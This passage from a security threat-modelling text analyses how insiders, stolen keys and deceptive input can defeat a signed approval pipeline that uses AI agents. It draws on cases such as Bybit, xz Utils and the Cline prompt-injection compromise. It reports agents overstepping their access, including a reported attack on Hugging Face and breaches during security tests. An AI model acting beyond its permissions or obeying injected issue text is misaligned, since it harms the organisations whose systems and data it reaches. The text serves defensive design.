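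The security company Sygnia investigated the theft and traced the likely root cause to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s infrastructure, according to its report, quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. It had found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. Bybit has an interest in that conclusion, but Safe{Wallet} confirmed the findings and attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which used a Safe{Wallet} developer's credentials.

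Several protections failed:

- **Access to the web interface:** The attackers stole temporary login tokens that let them into Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account without the second login check, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.
- **Integrity of the code:** The security company Elastic reports that an archived copy of the web application from 19 February already contained the malicious code. The signers used the altered application two days later.
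- **Detection:** The code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so other customers had little chance of noticing it. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that it disappeared from Safe{Wallet}'s storage two minutes after the theft. Investigators found copies in a browser cache.
- **Independent approval:** The signers approved a transaction that the altered interface had made look legitimate.

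The thieves didn't need to steal the signers' keys. The signatures covered the malicious transaction, so a digest check after signing wouldn't have helped. Requiring more signatures would have added little protection if every signer relied on the same web interface.

The human approver in the access pipeline faces the same risk. A deceptive web page could show a file that grants access to the finance group while sending the signing program a file that names all staff. The signing program should open the file itself, display the group and the folder, and sign the digest of the exact bytes it opened. It should run on a separate device, with software that the web page's supplier can't change. Displaying only the digest would not be enough, because the approver can't tell from its 64 characters which group gets access.

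## Operators and administrators who abuse legitimate access

A separate signing device protects the human approver only while nobody hostile controls its software, and somebody in the company has to be able to update that software. The attackers described so far had to deceive a reviewer, steal a key or resend an old bundle to get past the pipeline's checks, but an operator can switch a check off. The executor then applies a bad file without any error, because the file satisfies the new settings.

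### What each insider can switch off

SLSA sorts insiders by access. A contributor can only propose changes, while a project maintainer can also add contributors and change the project's security controls. An administrator of the hosting platform can bypass the maintainer's controls, change how the platform behaves and reach its signing keys. For the access pipeline, the list of insiders also needs separate entries for the people who edit the reviewer agent's instructions, the trusted key list and the policy.

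| Insider | What they can switch off | What still works against them |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor, such as an employee who files tickets | Nothing | All three of the executor's conditions |
| Repository administrator, who runs the store for the policy and key list | The rule that someone must review a new policy or key list | The digest check on the configuration file |
| Platform administrator | All three conditions, by replacing the executor or using its cloud credentials directly | Only limits and records outside the platform |
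| Editor of the reviewer agent's instructions | The agent's judgement, so that it approves everything | The human approval, the release signature and the policy check |
| Editor of the trusted key list | Both approvals and the release signature, by listing their own keys for all three roles | The policy check |
| Editor of the policy | The policy check | Both approvals and the release signature |

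Together, the last two editors can defeat all three conditions without modifying the executor. In the pipeline as first described, the operator does both jobs, so one person can defeat them alone.

| Field | Rogue operator |
|---|---|
| Goal | Access to the sales reports for someone outside the company |
| Starting access | An administrator's account on the platform, with the right to edit the policy and the key list |
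| Capabilities | Can change which keys and actions the executor accepts, then restore the old settings; can delete logs on the platform |
| Limits | Can't copy the human approver's key out of its hardware; can't change records that other people hold |
| Evidence left | Changes to settings, if a log outside the platform records them; the cloud provider's record of the new access |
| What would stop it | A second person's signature on every change to the policy, the key list and the executor's program |

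This is the first of the four attackers who can realistically seek access from outside the company. The policy check stops the other three from gaining access.

### SLSA's administrator threats

In one of SLSA's examples, a repository administrator removes the rule that protects a branch, makes a change and then restores the rule to hide what happened. The operator can do the same in the access pipeline. At 09:00, they add their own keys to the trusted list and insert a policy line that permits public access. The executor applies the operator's file at 09:05. By 09:10 the operator has restored all the settings, so an auditor who inspects them the next day finds nothing wrong.

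Auditors therefore need the history of each control as well as its current state. SLSA calls this continuity. A control counts only from the revision at which it started, and if anyone adds a revision while the control is off, continuity must be re-established from a new revision. The executor could likewise reject a policy unless the policy's record shows continuous review since the last version the executor accepted.

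An earlier version of SLSA's threat list required administrators to follow the same controls as everyone else, with a separate review for changes to the controls. Version 1.2 calls for measures that prevent or detect abuse, such as two-person approval and audit logs. The older rule is clearer, but a platform administrator can change the software that would enforce it.

In one of SLSA's examples of platform abuse, on-call engineers can log in to build machines to fix problems, and an attacker uses that access to alter a build in progress. In another, an employee of a hosting service installs a modified server that sends malicious source code to one customer and the normal code to everyone else. The operator of the access pipeline could similarly send a loose policy to the executor and show the strict one to auditors. To expose the difference, the executor would have to send someone outside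 the operator's control the digest of the policy it used.

The third threat targets the verifier's recorded expectations, which are the values it compares with each artifact. In the access pipeline, these are the key list and the policy. SLSA describes a package whose producer can edit the file that names its official source repository. An attacker adds a second repository to the file and builds a malicious package from that repository, which then passes every check. SLSA's remedy is to require authorisation, such as two-party review, for every change to the expectations.

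### Why consumers have to judge the platform

Several of these entries end with the advice that consumers should not accept a platform's claims unless they trust its controls on administrators. A stricter signature check can't replace that judgement, because the platform signs its own attestations and SLSA assumes that the platform's administrators can access the signing keys. A dishonest administrator could therefore sign a false statement that no administrator had interfered.

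SLSA has no levels yet for how well a platform controls its staff, although a future Platform Operations track may add them. For now, a platform can publish its own answers to SLSA's assessment questions or have an outside auditor certify them. A certified platform can keep its evidence private, so customers may have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

Consumers can also trust a platform at a lower level than it claims. For example, SLSA's sample verifier settings accept one platform's claims only up to Source Level 2, although the platform claims Level 3. In the access pipeline, the company is both the platform's owner and its customer, so the assessor should not report to the operator.

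### Recent insider cases

Court cases from 2026 involve ordinary administrative access, not forged signatures. An infrastructure engineer at the industrial gas company Messer North America received 32 months in prison for an attack that *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) dates to 2023. He deleted administrators' accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin, according to *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026).

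In another case, a US government contractor dismissed twin brothers over a video call but cut off only one brother's access. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that the other issued commands for 56 minutes. He deleted about 96 databases of government information and destroyed logs. He had locked other users out and begun deleting within six minutes, according to Sims in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. The company's background checks had missed the seriousness of the brothers' earlier computer crimes.

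The longest-lasting failure was at a school district in Iowa. A support specialist's credentials still worked after he left in April 2023, and he attacked the district's systems for more than a year and a half, according to SC Media's *Former IT employee sentenced to 21 months for school district cyberattack*.

In the last two cases, the company and the school district could have prevented much of the damage by revoking access on time. But all three attacks were destructive and easy to notice, and prosecutors only see insiders who get caught, so these cases don't show how often an operator quietly changes a setting or whether anyone would find out.

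### How an outsider became an insider at xz Utils

Some insiders start as outsiders and earn their access. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, for almost two and a half years before anyone discovered their backdoor. The main steps below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
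| April to June 2022 | Other names, probably fake, press the only maintainer to accept help |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the project |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release and redirects an automated testing service's bug reports to themselves |
| February and March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes two releases with a backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | A developer outside the project reports the backdoor |

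The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected servers without logging in. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, credit the discovery partly to luck. A database developer at Microsoft noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and investigated.

Signatures didn't help because they were genuine. The original maintainer, Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both releases. By then, according to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan had been promoted to co-maintainer and no longer needed anyone's approval to add code.

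An old SLSA draft includes a note about whether to class this case as a producer threat. The classification matters because SLSA doesn't cover malicious producers, and the xz attacker had become one of the two maintainers who made up the producer.

The release process was the weakest point. The timeline shows that the hidden payload was in the repository, inside test files, although Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan didn't push malicious code there. The code that activated the payload was only in the release packages, which Jia Tan built by hand. Larhzu describes the files in the repository as harmless without that code. If a hosted platform had built the packages directly from the repository, the backdoor would have stayed inactive, or Jia Tan would have had to put the activating code where others could read it.

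*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes review by several parties, provenance checks and monitoring of contributors' behaviour. Such a review would have been hard to arrange at xz, an unpaid hobby project whose maintainer was already short of time, and the attacker's other identities might have volunteered as reviewers. A company has an advantage because it knows who its employees are.

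In the access pipeline, the equivalent might be a contractor who spends a year fixing policy rules and then offers to maintain the key list. The company should treat giving the contractor that role as a change to the key list, and require approval from two people who don't depend on the contractor's help. It should still require review of the contractor's later changes.

### Separation of duties

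Separation of duties means that no party can complete a sensitive action alone. The access pipeline applies this rule to configuration files but not yet to its own settings. The executor should accept a new policy or key list only if two of three named people have signed it, and none of the three should administer the executor. The company has to install these people's public keys by a separate route, because a key list can't safely supply the keys used to approve it.

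Requiring two signatures doesn't help if the signers collude or approve without reading. It also doesn't stop a platform administrator who can replace the executor with a program that never checks signatures. New versions of the executor therefore need two approvals too, and the computer it runs on should refuse to run any version without them. Whoever administers that computer is still in the trusted computing base.

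Different people should run signing and verification. An administrator of the reviewer agent's signing program could then obtain false approvals from the agent but couldn't add keys to the list. The executor's administrator could still bypass the checks but couldn't produce signatures to make the result look normal afterwards. Separating the roles helps little if both systems are in one cloud account whose owner can override everyone. The xz project benefited from a similar separation, perhaps by accident. Its maintainer, Larhzu, had sole control of the project's main website and a second set of repositories, so he could restore the project there while its GitHub accounts were suspended.

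Someone other than the people whose actions are logged should keep the logs. The platform should send each entry immediately to a store that the operator can't edit, such as a transparency log with outside witnesses. The twin who destroyed logs could do so because his account had access to them. An operator might also stop entries at their source, so the store's owner needs alerts when entries stop arriving as well as when they show suspicious events.

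Time-limited access removes rights that nobody is using. In an illustrative case, three administrators with permanent access have 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 account-hours a year. If they instead request access four times a month in total, for two hours each time, this falls to 4 × 12 × 2 = 96 hours, or about 0.4% of the original figure. The reduction helps greatly against forgotten accounts and stolen passwords, but less against a current administrator, who can choose when to request access and needs only ten minutes for the attack described above.

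The last remedy is independent verification by the recipient. In the access pipeline, the folder's owner could run a small program that can read the cloud account's settings but not change them. Every hour, it would compare the people who can open the folder with those listed in the last approved file. It would have detected the public access the operator granted, even after the policy was back to normal, but only if that access was still in place at the next check. A permanent block on public access, set in the cloud account by a different administrator, would prevent the exposure instead of reporting it.

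SLSA discusses a similar idea for software, in which two or more independent platforms build the same source and compare the results. It warns that platforms that run the same software may share a vulnerability, and that rebuilding can't reveal malicious source code. The folder owner's program has the same limits. It should keep its own copy of the approvers' keys, and it can't verify that an approved request was justified.

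### A rule for emergencies

Strict separation creates a problem when something urgent happens and an approver is unavailable. If the company has no procedure for this, an administrator will probably use whatever powerful account still works, and staff will get used to seeing that account in the logs. SLSA's approach to permanently removing content from a source repository is a good model. It allows removal only for legal or privacy reasons, requires a documented process, and recommends that an administrator and another trusted person act together.

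An emergency rule for the access pipeline could work like this:

1. An emergency grant gives one named person read access to one folder for at most four hours. It can't change the policy, the key list, the logs or anyone's administrator rights.
2. An administrator requests the grant, and an on-call manager from another team approves it. Each signs with their own key, and neither may be the person who gets access.
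3. The executor verifies both signatures, alerts the folder's owner and records the request in the outside log before it grants anything.
4. The executor removes the access after four hours unless the ordinary approvals have arrived.
5. On the next working day, someone who took no part reviews the grant. A third emergency in one month triggers a review of the ordinary process.

Suppose an accountant needs the sales reports at 22:00 on a Saturday and the human approver doesn't answer. The administrator signs the request at 22:05 and the manager signs at 22:20, which gives the accountant access for four hours, until 02:20. A rogue administrator acting alone could sign the request but would not get access. Two dishonest signers could still get four hours of access, enough to copy every report. For the most sensitive folders, the company may prefer to wait until Monday.

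Administrators can also abuse the power to remove access in an emergency. The Messer engineer did his damage by locking people out. A single administrator might reasonably suspend an ordinary user, but suspending another administrator should require two people.

The rule depends on a working executor. In case the executor fails, the company can keep a sealed account with direct access to the cloud and split its credentials between two people in different teams. The cloud provider should send an alert outside the company's platform whenever someone uses the account, and the company should replace the credentials after each use.

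### Agents as insiders

Like an employee, an agent with standing credentials (ones that remain valid between tasks) has legitimate access and information about how the system works, and its harmful actions produce normal-looking log entries. MAESTRO's *Worked Example* models three agents that review code, set up infrastructure and deploy software. It lists a malicious insider and a compromised agent as separate threats, and rates both as highly capable but the insider as more relevant. The system is hypothetical, so these ratings are only judgements.

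The example also lists harmful model output that nobody intended. In one scenario, the infrastructure agent invents a network rule that opens a port to the outside. The rule survives later deployments because the system has recorded it as part of the intended setup. An insider profile that starts with a motive would miss this case.

Deterrence also works differently for agents and employees. Under SLSA, signed provenance from a hosted platform is meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, so logs and signatures help to detect its actions but can't be relied on to deter them. However, a company can revoke all of an agent's credentials after every task, which few employees would accept.

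In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the same year that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Misconfiguration partly explains these incidents, since Anthropic set up its tests wrongly and the agents may have had access that nobody meant to give them. If so, the agents resembled employees with excessive permissions more than saboteurs.

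The explanation affects what to repair, but a threat model can use the same profile in both cases. It should list everything the agent's credentials permit and assume the agent might do any of it. In the access pipeline, the two agents hold no cloud credentials, so the list is short. It would grow quickly if the company added a maintenance agent that could restart the executor or edit the policy. That agent and anyone who could edit its instructions would belong in the table of insiders as administrators. The agent should receive credentials for one task at a time. It should never hold either signing role in the emergency rule, because an attacker can easily write a ticket that sounds urgent.

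## Which combinations of attackers defeat the pipeline

The threat model initially assumed, for simplicity, that no attacker holds two positions at once. In practice, the author of a malicious ticket may also have a stolen key, and an administrator may know an approver who signs anything. The team can use an attack tree to find the cheapest attack for a given set of costs, but they also need a full list of the combinations that defeat the pipeline.

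### Minimal compromise sets

A minimal compromise set is a group of failures that together let a harmful change execute, where removing any one of them stops it:

```
S is a minimal compromise set if
  the change executes when every failure in S has happened, and
  it no longer executes if any one failure is taken out of S
```

A pipeline usually has several such sets, and they can differ in size. A set with one member is a single point of failure.

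*PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) compares two designs for PyPI, Python's public package collection. In the first, PyPI signs every package with keys on its own servers, so an attacker who breaks into the servers can forge any package. In the second, developers also sign their packages, so an attacker needs both the break-in and the developer's key to forge a package from an established project. A newly registered project still depends on a key on PyPI's servers, and the break-in alone is enough to forge its packages until an administrator moves it to the safer group. Administrators might do this once a month. The proposal is still a draft, and it assumes that nobody steals the keys PyPI keeps offline.

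An attack can need fewer people than the set has members, because one ticket can deceive two reviewers and one operator can edit two lists.

### The sets for the access pipeline

The analysis uses the access pipeline in its original form, with the three acceptance conditions and none of the added remedies. It also makes four assumptions:

- Every attacker can send files to the release service, which packs any file that has two valid approvals.
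- One account is enough to edit the key list, and one is enough to edit the policy.
- The human approver reviews and signs through a web page.
- The policy has always refused public access and administrator rights, so no old bundle contains them.

Each attacker profile contributes different failures.

| Attacker | Possible failures |
|---|---|
| Author of a malicious proposal | The reviewer agent approves a bad file; the human approver approves a bad file |
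| Holder of a stolen or misused key | Theft of the reviewer agent's key, the human approver's key or the release key |
| Party who alters artifacts between steps | A relay resends an old bundle; the approver's screen shows a false file |
| Insider who operates the system | Hostile control of the key list, the policy or the executor |

A careless or corrupt human approver counts as a deceived one here, because the executor receives the same signature.

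The policy check stops a key thief from making only those changes that the policy forbids, as in the four-agent experiment by Safin and colleagues. Permitted and forbidden changes therefore need separate analyses.

**Permitted changes.** Suppose the attacker wants to give the marketing group read access to the sales reports. The policy allows read access for any internal group, so the third condition offers no protection. Three failures are each sufficient:

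- An attacker who controls the executor can use its cloud credentials directly.
- An attacker who controls the key list can add their own keys for all three roles.
- A relay can resend an old bundle, although this only restores access that the company once approved.

Any other attack needs both approvals for the same file. An attacker can get the reviewer agent's approval by deceiving the agent or stealing its key. They can get the human's by deceiving the person, falsifying the display or stealing the person's key. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, which brings the total to nine minimal sets.

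If the attacker instead wants a forbidden change, such as public access, controlling the executor is still enough. Every other attack has to change the policy and also satisfy the first two conditions, through either the key list or one of the six pairs of approvals. That makes 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 minimal sets.

The next table applies this reasoning to specific combinations.

| Failures | Permitted change | Forbidden change | Reason |
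|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal deceives both reviewers | Executes; minimal | Refused | Both approvals are genuine, but the policy still applies |
| Theft of both approval keys | Executes; minimal | Refused | The thief replaces both reviews but can't change the policy |
| Deceived reviewer agent and false human display | Executes; minimal | Refused | The agent and the human sign the same bad file for different reasons |
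| Theft of the release key alone | Refused | Refused | The thief has no approvals |
| Old bundle resent | Executes; minimal | Refused | The old signatures are still valid |
| Control of the policy alone | Refused | Refused | The attacker has no approvals |
| Control of the key list and the policy | Executes; the key list alone is enough | Executes; minimal | The attacker defines both the valid signers and the permitted actions |
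| Compromised executor | Executes; minimal | Executes; minimal | The executor can skip all three conditions |

The release key doesn't appear in any minimal set, because anyone with two approvals can get a release signature without compromising the key, but that doesn't make the signature useless. Zheng and Yang found something similar when they removed CONTINUITY's checks one at a time. Without the check on where a task's authority came from, 16 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting succeeded again. Removing the rule that authority can't grow along the way let none through, because other checks rejected the same faults. They warn against concluding that such a rule is unnecessary.

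The approvals themselves should contain both the version number and the single-use number. If only the release service signed these numbers, a thief with the release key could defeat the replay protection by attaching new numbers to an old file and its old approvals.

### Hiding a change takes more failures

Sigstore's *Threat Model* is a close published precedent for this kind of table. Sigstore issues short-lived signing certificates to people and programs after they log in, and records the certificates and signatures in public logs. The document lists what an attacker gains by compromising each component and several combinations of components.

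Compromising the certificate authority is enough to sign any software in anyone's name. An attacker who also controls the certificate log can change the apparent dates of old certificates, and one who controls the log's monitors as well can stop them from reporting the change. Compromising the monitors alone gives the attacker nothing. Most compromises beyond the certificate authority help the attacker avoid detection or make recovery harder.

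In the access pipeline, too, an attacker who compromises the executor can grant access, but if the folder's owner runs an independent check every hour, the attacker must also defeat that check to keep the access for long. A team can separately list the combinations that allow undetected changes. It may accept a single point of failure for a change that it would notice and reverse within an hour, but not if the change exposes secret reports immediately.

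### Shared dependencies

If members of a set share a dependency, defeating the pipeline takes fewer separate failures than the set's size suggests. A shared dependency is a component, account or person whose failure causes several members to fail at once.

| Shared dependency | What looks separate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One model behind both agents | The proposer's and the reviewer's judgement | A document that misleads the proposer will probably mislead the reviewer too |
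| An agent's summary on the approver's screen | The agent's and the human's judgement | Deceiving the agent may also deceive the human |
| One administrator over both signing computers | The two approval keys | One account can produce both approvals |
| One login provider for all signers | The signers' identities | The provider can vouch for an impostor in every role |
| One cloud account for the executor, key list and policy | The executor and its settings | The account's owner can defeat all three conditions |

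The first dependency matters most against an outsider, who has to mislead the proposer before there is a bad file to review. The human approver still offers some protection, but the second dependency can remove that too, because reviewers who share a source of information tend to miss the same files.

Signers who use short-lived certificates depend on login providers, which are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the pipeline's data flows. According to Sigstore, an attacker who takes over one account can sign whatever that account may sign, and one who takes over the provider can sign whatever any of its accounts may sign. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, but the login protocol gives it no way to check whether an account uses one.

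*DiVerify* (2024) notes that attackers have compromised both login providers and signing software, which earlier designs trusted. It requires the signer to pass a minimum number of identity checks from several sources, so one provider is no longer enough. An earlier version of *DiVerify* reports minimal overhead for a prototype built on Sigstore. The benefit depends on the checks being separate, so two login services add little if the same administrator can reset passwords in both.

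To find shared dependencies, a team can take each set with more than one member and list who can update, reset, back up or log in to each part. Any name listed for more than one part needs attention.

Suppose the access pipeline has the third dependency. The reviewer agent's signing program runs on a company server, the human approver's key is on a company laptop, and one administrator account installs software on both. An attacker who takes over that account can produce both approvals. The table shows what happens if nothing else fails, and then if a further failure occurs.

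| Further failure | Permitted, before | Permitted, after | Forbidden, before | Forbidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | **Executes** | Refused | Refused |
| One proposal deceives both reviewers | Executes | Executes | Refused | Refused |
| Theft of both approval keys | Executes | Executes | Refused | Refused |
| Deceived reviewer agent and false human display | Executes | Executes | Refused | Refused |
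| Theft of the release key alone | Refused | **Executes** | Refused | Refused |
| Old bundle resent | Executes | Executes | Refused | Refused |
| Control of the policy alone | Refused | **Executes** | Refused | **Executes** |
| Control of the key list and the policy | Executes | Executes | Executes | Executes |
| Compromised executor | Executes | Executes | Executes | Executes |

For a permitted change, the administrator account is all the attacker needs. For a forbidden change, eight sets shrink to two single failures, either the policy or the executor. The company may have given the policy and the key list to different editors so that neither could defeat the pipeline alone, but the policy's editor can now do so without the key list.

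This failure would be hard to detect from the signatures because both come from the correct keys. The administrator might also be able to add false entries to the signers' logs. Storing the keys in hardware wouldn't prevent this failure, because someone who controls the signing computers can still request signatures. The approver needs a separate signing device that this administrator can't update.

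### Three mitigations, ranked

A mitigation removes a set if the failures in that set are no longer enough to defeat the pipeline. The ranking again uses the original pipeline, which has nine permitted and eight forbidden sets.

| Rank | Mitigation | Permitted sets removed | Forbidden sets removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit the executor's cloud credentials so they can't grant public access or administrator rights | 0 of 9 | 8 of 8 | One-time setup by an administrator outside the pipeline; exceptions for folders that should be public |
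| 2 | List in the policy which groups may read each folder | 8 of 9 | 0 of 8 | Continuing work for folder owners; a policy change for every new group |
| 3 | Require two of three people to sign changes to the policy and key list | 1 of 9 | 7 of 8 | Two people's time for each change; delays when signers are away |

The first mitigation takes little effort to implement and works even against a compromised executor, as long as the executor can't use its credentials to lift the limit. It doesn't protect the reports from someone who gets access for an internal group, copies the files through a staff account and takes them out of the company.

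The second mitigation addresses that attack by forbidding the change. An attacker who has both approvals, controls the key list or resends the March bundle now needs to change the policy as well. Only a compromised executor is still enough on its own, because its job requires permission to grant internal access. The list of groups must be kept current, however, because the March bundle will still work if nobody removes the marketing group.

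On the original count, the third mitigation removes as many sets as either of the others, but the first has already removed most of them. The third becomes more valuable after the second, because the list of permitted groups is then the attacker's main target. The company should avoid using the same three people for both the policy and the key list, because two of them could then change both.

A separate signing device with a hardware key would also remove eight sets, four permitted and four forbidden, by preventing a false display and theft of the human's key. It ranks lower because an attacker could still deceive both reviewers with a convincing ticket, which was the cheapest attack in the illustrative attack tree. Replay protection removes only one set, but the company should still add it because that set has a single member and the fix takes little code.

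### What recent designs assume away

Research papers on signed agent pipelines usually state which attackers they consider. The table compares six of them with the four profiles.

| Design | Malicious proposal | Stolen or misused key | Alteration between steps | Operator or compromised platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requirement lists, Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No: trusts the code that signs, checks and commits |
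| Tokens and a policy check, Safin and colleagues | Yes | Yes: the attacker may have the signing secret | Not tested separately | Partly: a compromised validator, with a sound executor and policy |
| Signed tool manifests, Jamshidi and colleagues | Partly: blocks requests that break the policy | No: assumes that hardware protects the key | Yes | No: excludes insiders, compromised runtimes and malicious verifiers |
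| Hardware keystores, Sambrook and Sovio | Yes | Partly: covers misuse but not physical attacks | Partly: substituted documents and false tool descriptions | No: trusts the operating system's core and the operator |
| Verified skills, Metere | Yes, including skills an agent writes itself | No | Partly: rejects altered skills and older versions it can recognise | No: trusts the runtime and the log's storage |
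| CONTINUITY, Zheng and Yang | Yes | Partly: covers ordinary components' keys but not root keys | Yes | Partly: a compromised component, but not the verifier or the policy |

All six consider malicious content to some extent, and all six depend on sound code to make the system's final decision. In the access pipeline, that code is the executor, and compromising it alone is enough to defeat the pipeline for both kinds of change. A result of zero successful attacks therefore applies only to the attackers in the model, not to an operator who replaces the executor.

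The differences over stolen keys also matter when choosing a design. Zheng and Yang's guarantee allows for an attacker who can sign as one ordinary component, because a key for one role can't start a task or approve another component's work. It fails if the attacker gets a key that can grant authority to tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't extract any signing key. They name threshold signatures, remote attestation and independent monitoring as possible defences against stronger attackers, but don't test them.

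One design can sometimes meet another's assumptions. Hardware keystores could provide the protected keys that signed tool manifests need, but both designs depend on a sound operating system, and combining them doesn't remove that dependency. Zheng and Yang require every component's assumptions to follow from an earlier component's guarantees. A team could apply the same test to whole products before buying several.

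Three of the designs, by Sambrook and Sovio, Zheng and Yang, and Metere, can also send a request to a person when their automatic checks can't decide. Metere acknowledges that busy operators would approve everything automatically if this happened too often. A company that installed all three might send every request to the same approver, so one careless person could defeat several controls that look independent on a diagram.

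### The Cline package compromise

In February 2026, an unauthorised release of the AI coding assistant Cline followed a chain of failures involving three of the four profiles. The release affected Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages. The following account comes mainly from Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), which Cline published a week later.

| Date | Failed check | Attacker profile |
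|---|---|---|
| From 21 December 2025 | An agent that sorted incoming issue reports read text from any GitHub user and could run shell commands | Author of a malicious proposal |
| Same period | The release process used cached files that code in the agent's environment could replace | Party who alters artifacts between steps |
| Same period | The release process for nightly test versions had credentials that could also publish production versions | Holder of a stolen key |
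| 1 January to 9 February 2026 | Nobody dealt with a researcher's private report of the problem | None: a mistake by the operator |
| 9 February | Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active | None: a mistake by the operator |
| 17 February | The registry accepted a release from someone with the old token | Holder of a stolen key |

*Clinejection*, by the researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the nightly credentials had the same rights as the production ones because of how the registries manage access. The two sets looked separate, but an attacker needed to steal only one.

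Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure and began replacing its credentials. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but the page didn't list the exposed token. Eight days later, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

The evidence is stronger for the last step than for the first three. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms that an unauthorised party published the release with a compromised token. Rizwan explains how the vulnerable automation could expose the token and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release process. He doesn't identify who took the token or when. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" used this route.

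The release differed from the previous one only in its package settings, which made it install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline checked its other releases from the whole period of exposure and found no unauthorised ones.

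OSV rates the severity as low, but Rizwan goes too far in stating that OpenClaw posed no security risk. Sambrook and Sovio cite OpenClaw as a framework that lost private keys in under five minutes after an email injection, and mention a flaw that let an attacker run code after one click. Users who hadn't chosen to install it had no reason to watch for such problems. The damage was limited mainly by what the attacker chose to publish, since the token could have released a harmful program just as easily.

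At the registry, the valid token was a minimal compromise set by itself, and the earlier failures gave an outsider a way to obtain it. The token corresponds most closely to the executor's cloud credentials in the access pipeline, because whoever has it can carry out the final action without anyone's approval. An attacker who starts with access only to a text field may therefore be able to reach a single point of failure.

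Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each release now has signed provenance that names the source version and the automated run that produced it. If users or the registry checked the provenance, they would detect a release made outside the official process. The provenance wouldn't reveal malicious code that entered through the cache, because the official process would have built the package and the provenance would be accurate. Cline therefore also removed caching from every process that has publishing credentials.

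After replacing a credential, the company now tests the old one directly instead of relying on a management page. The access pipeline can do the same after removing a key. Someone sends the executor a harmless test bundle with an approval signed with the old key, and the replacement is complete only when the executor rejects the bundle.
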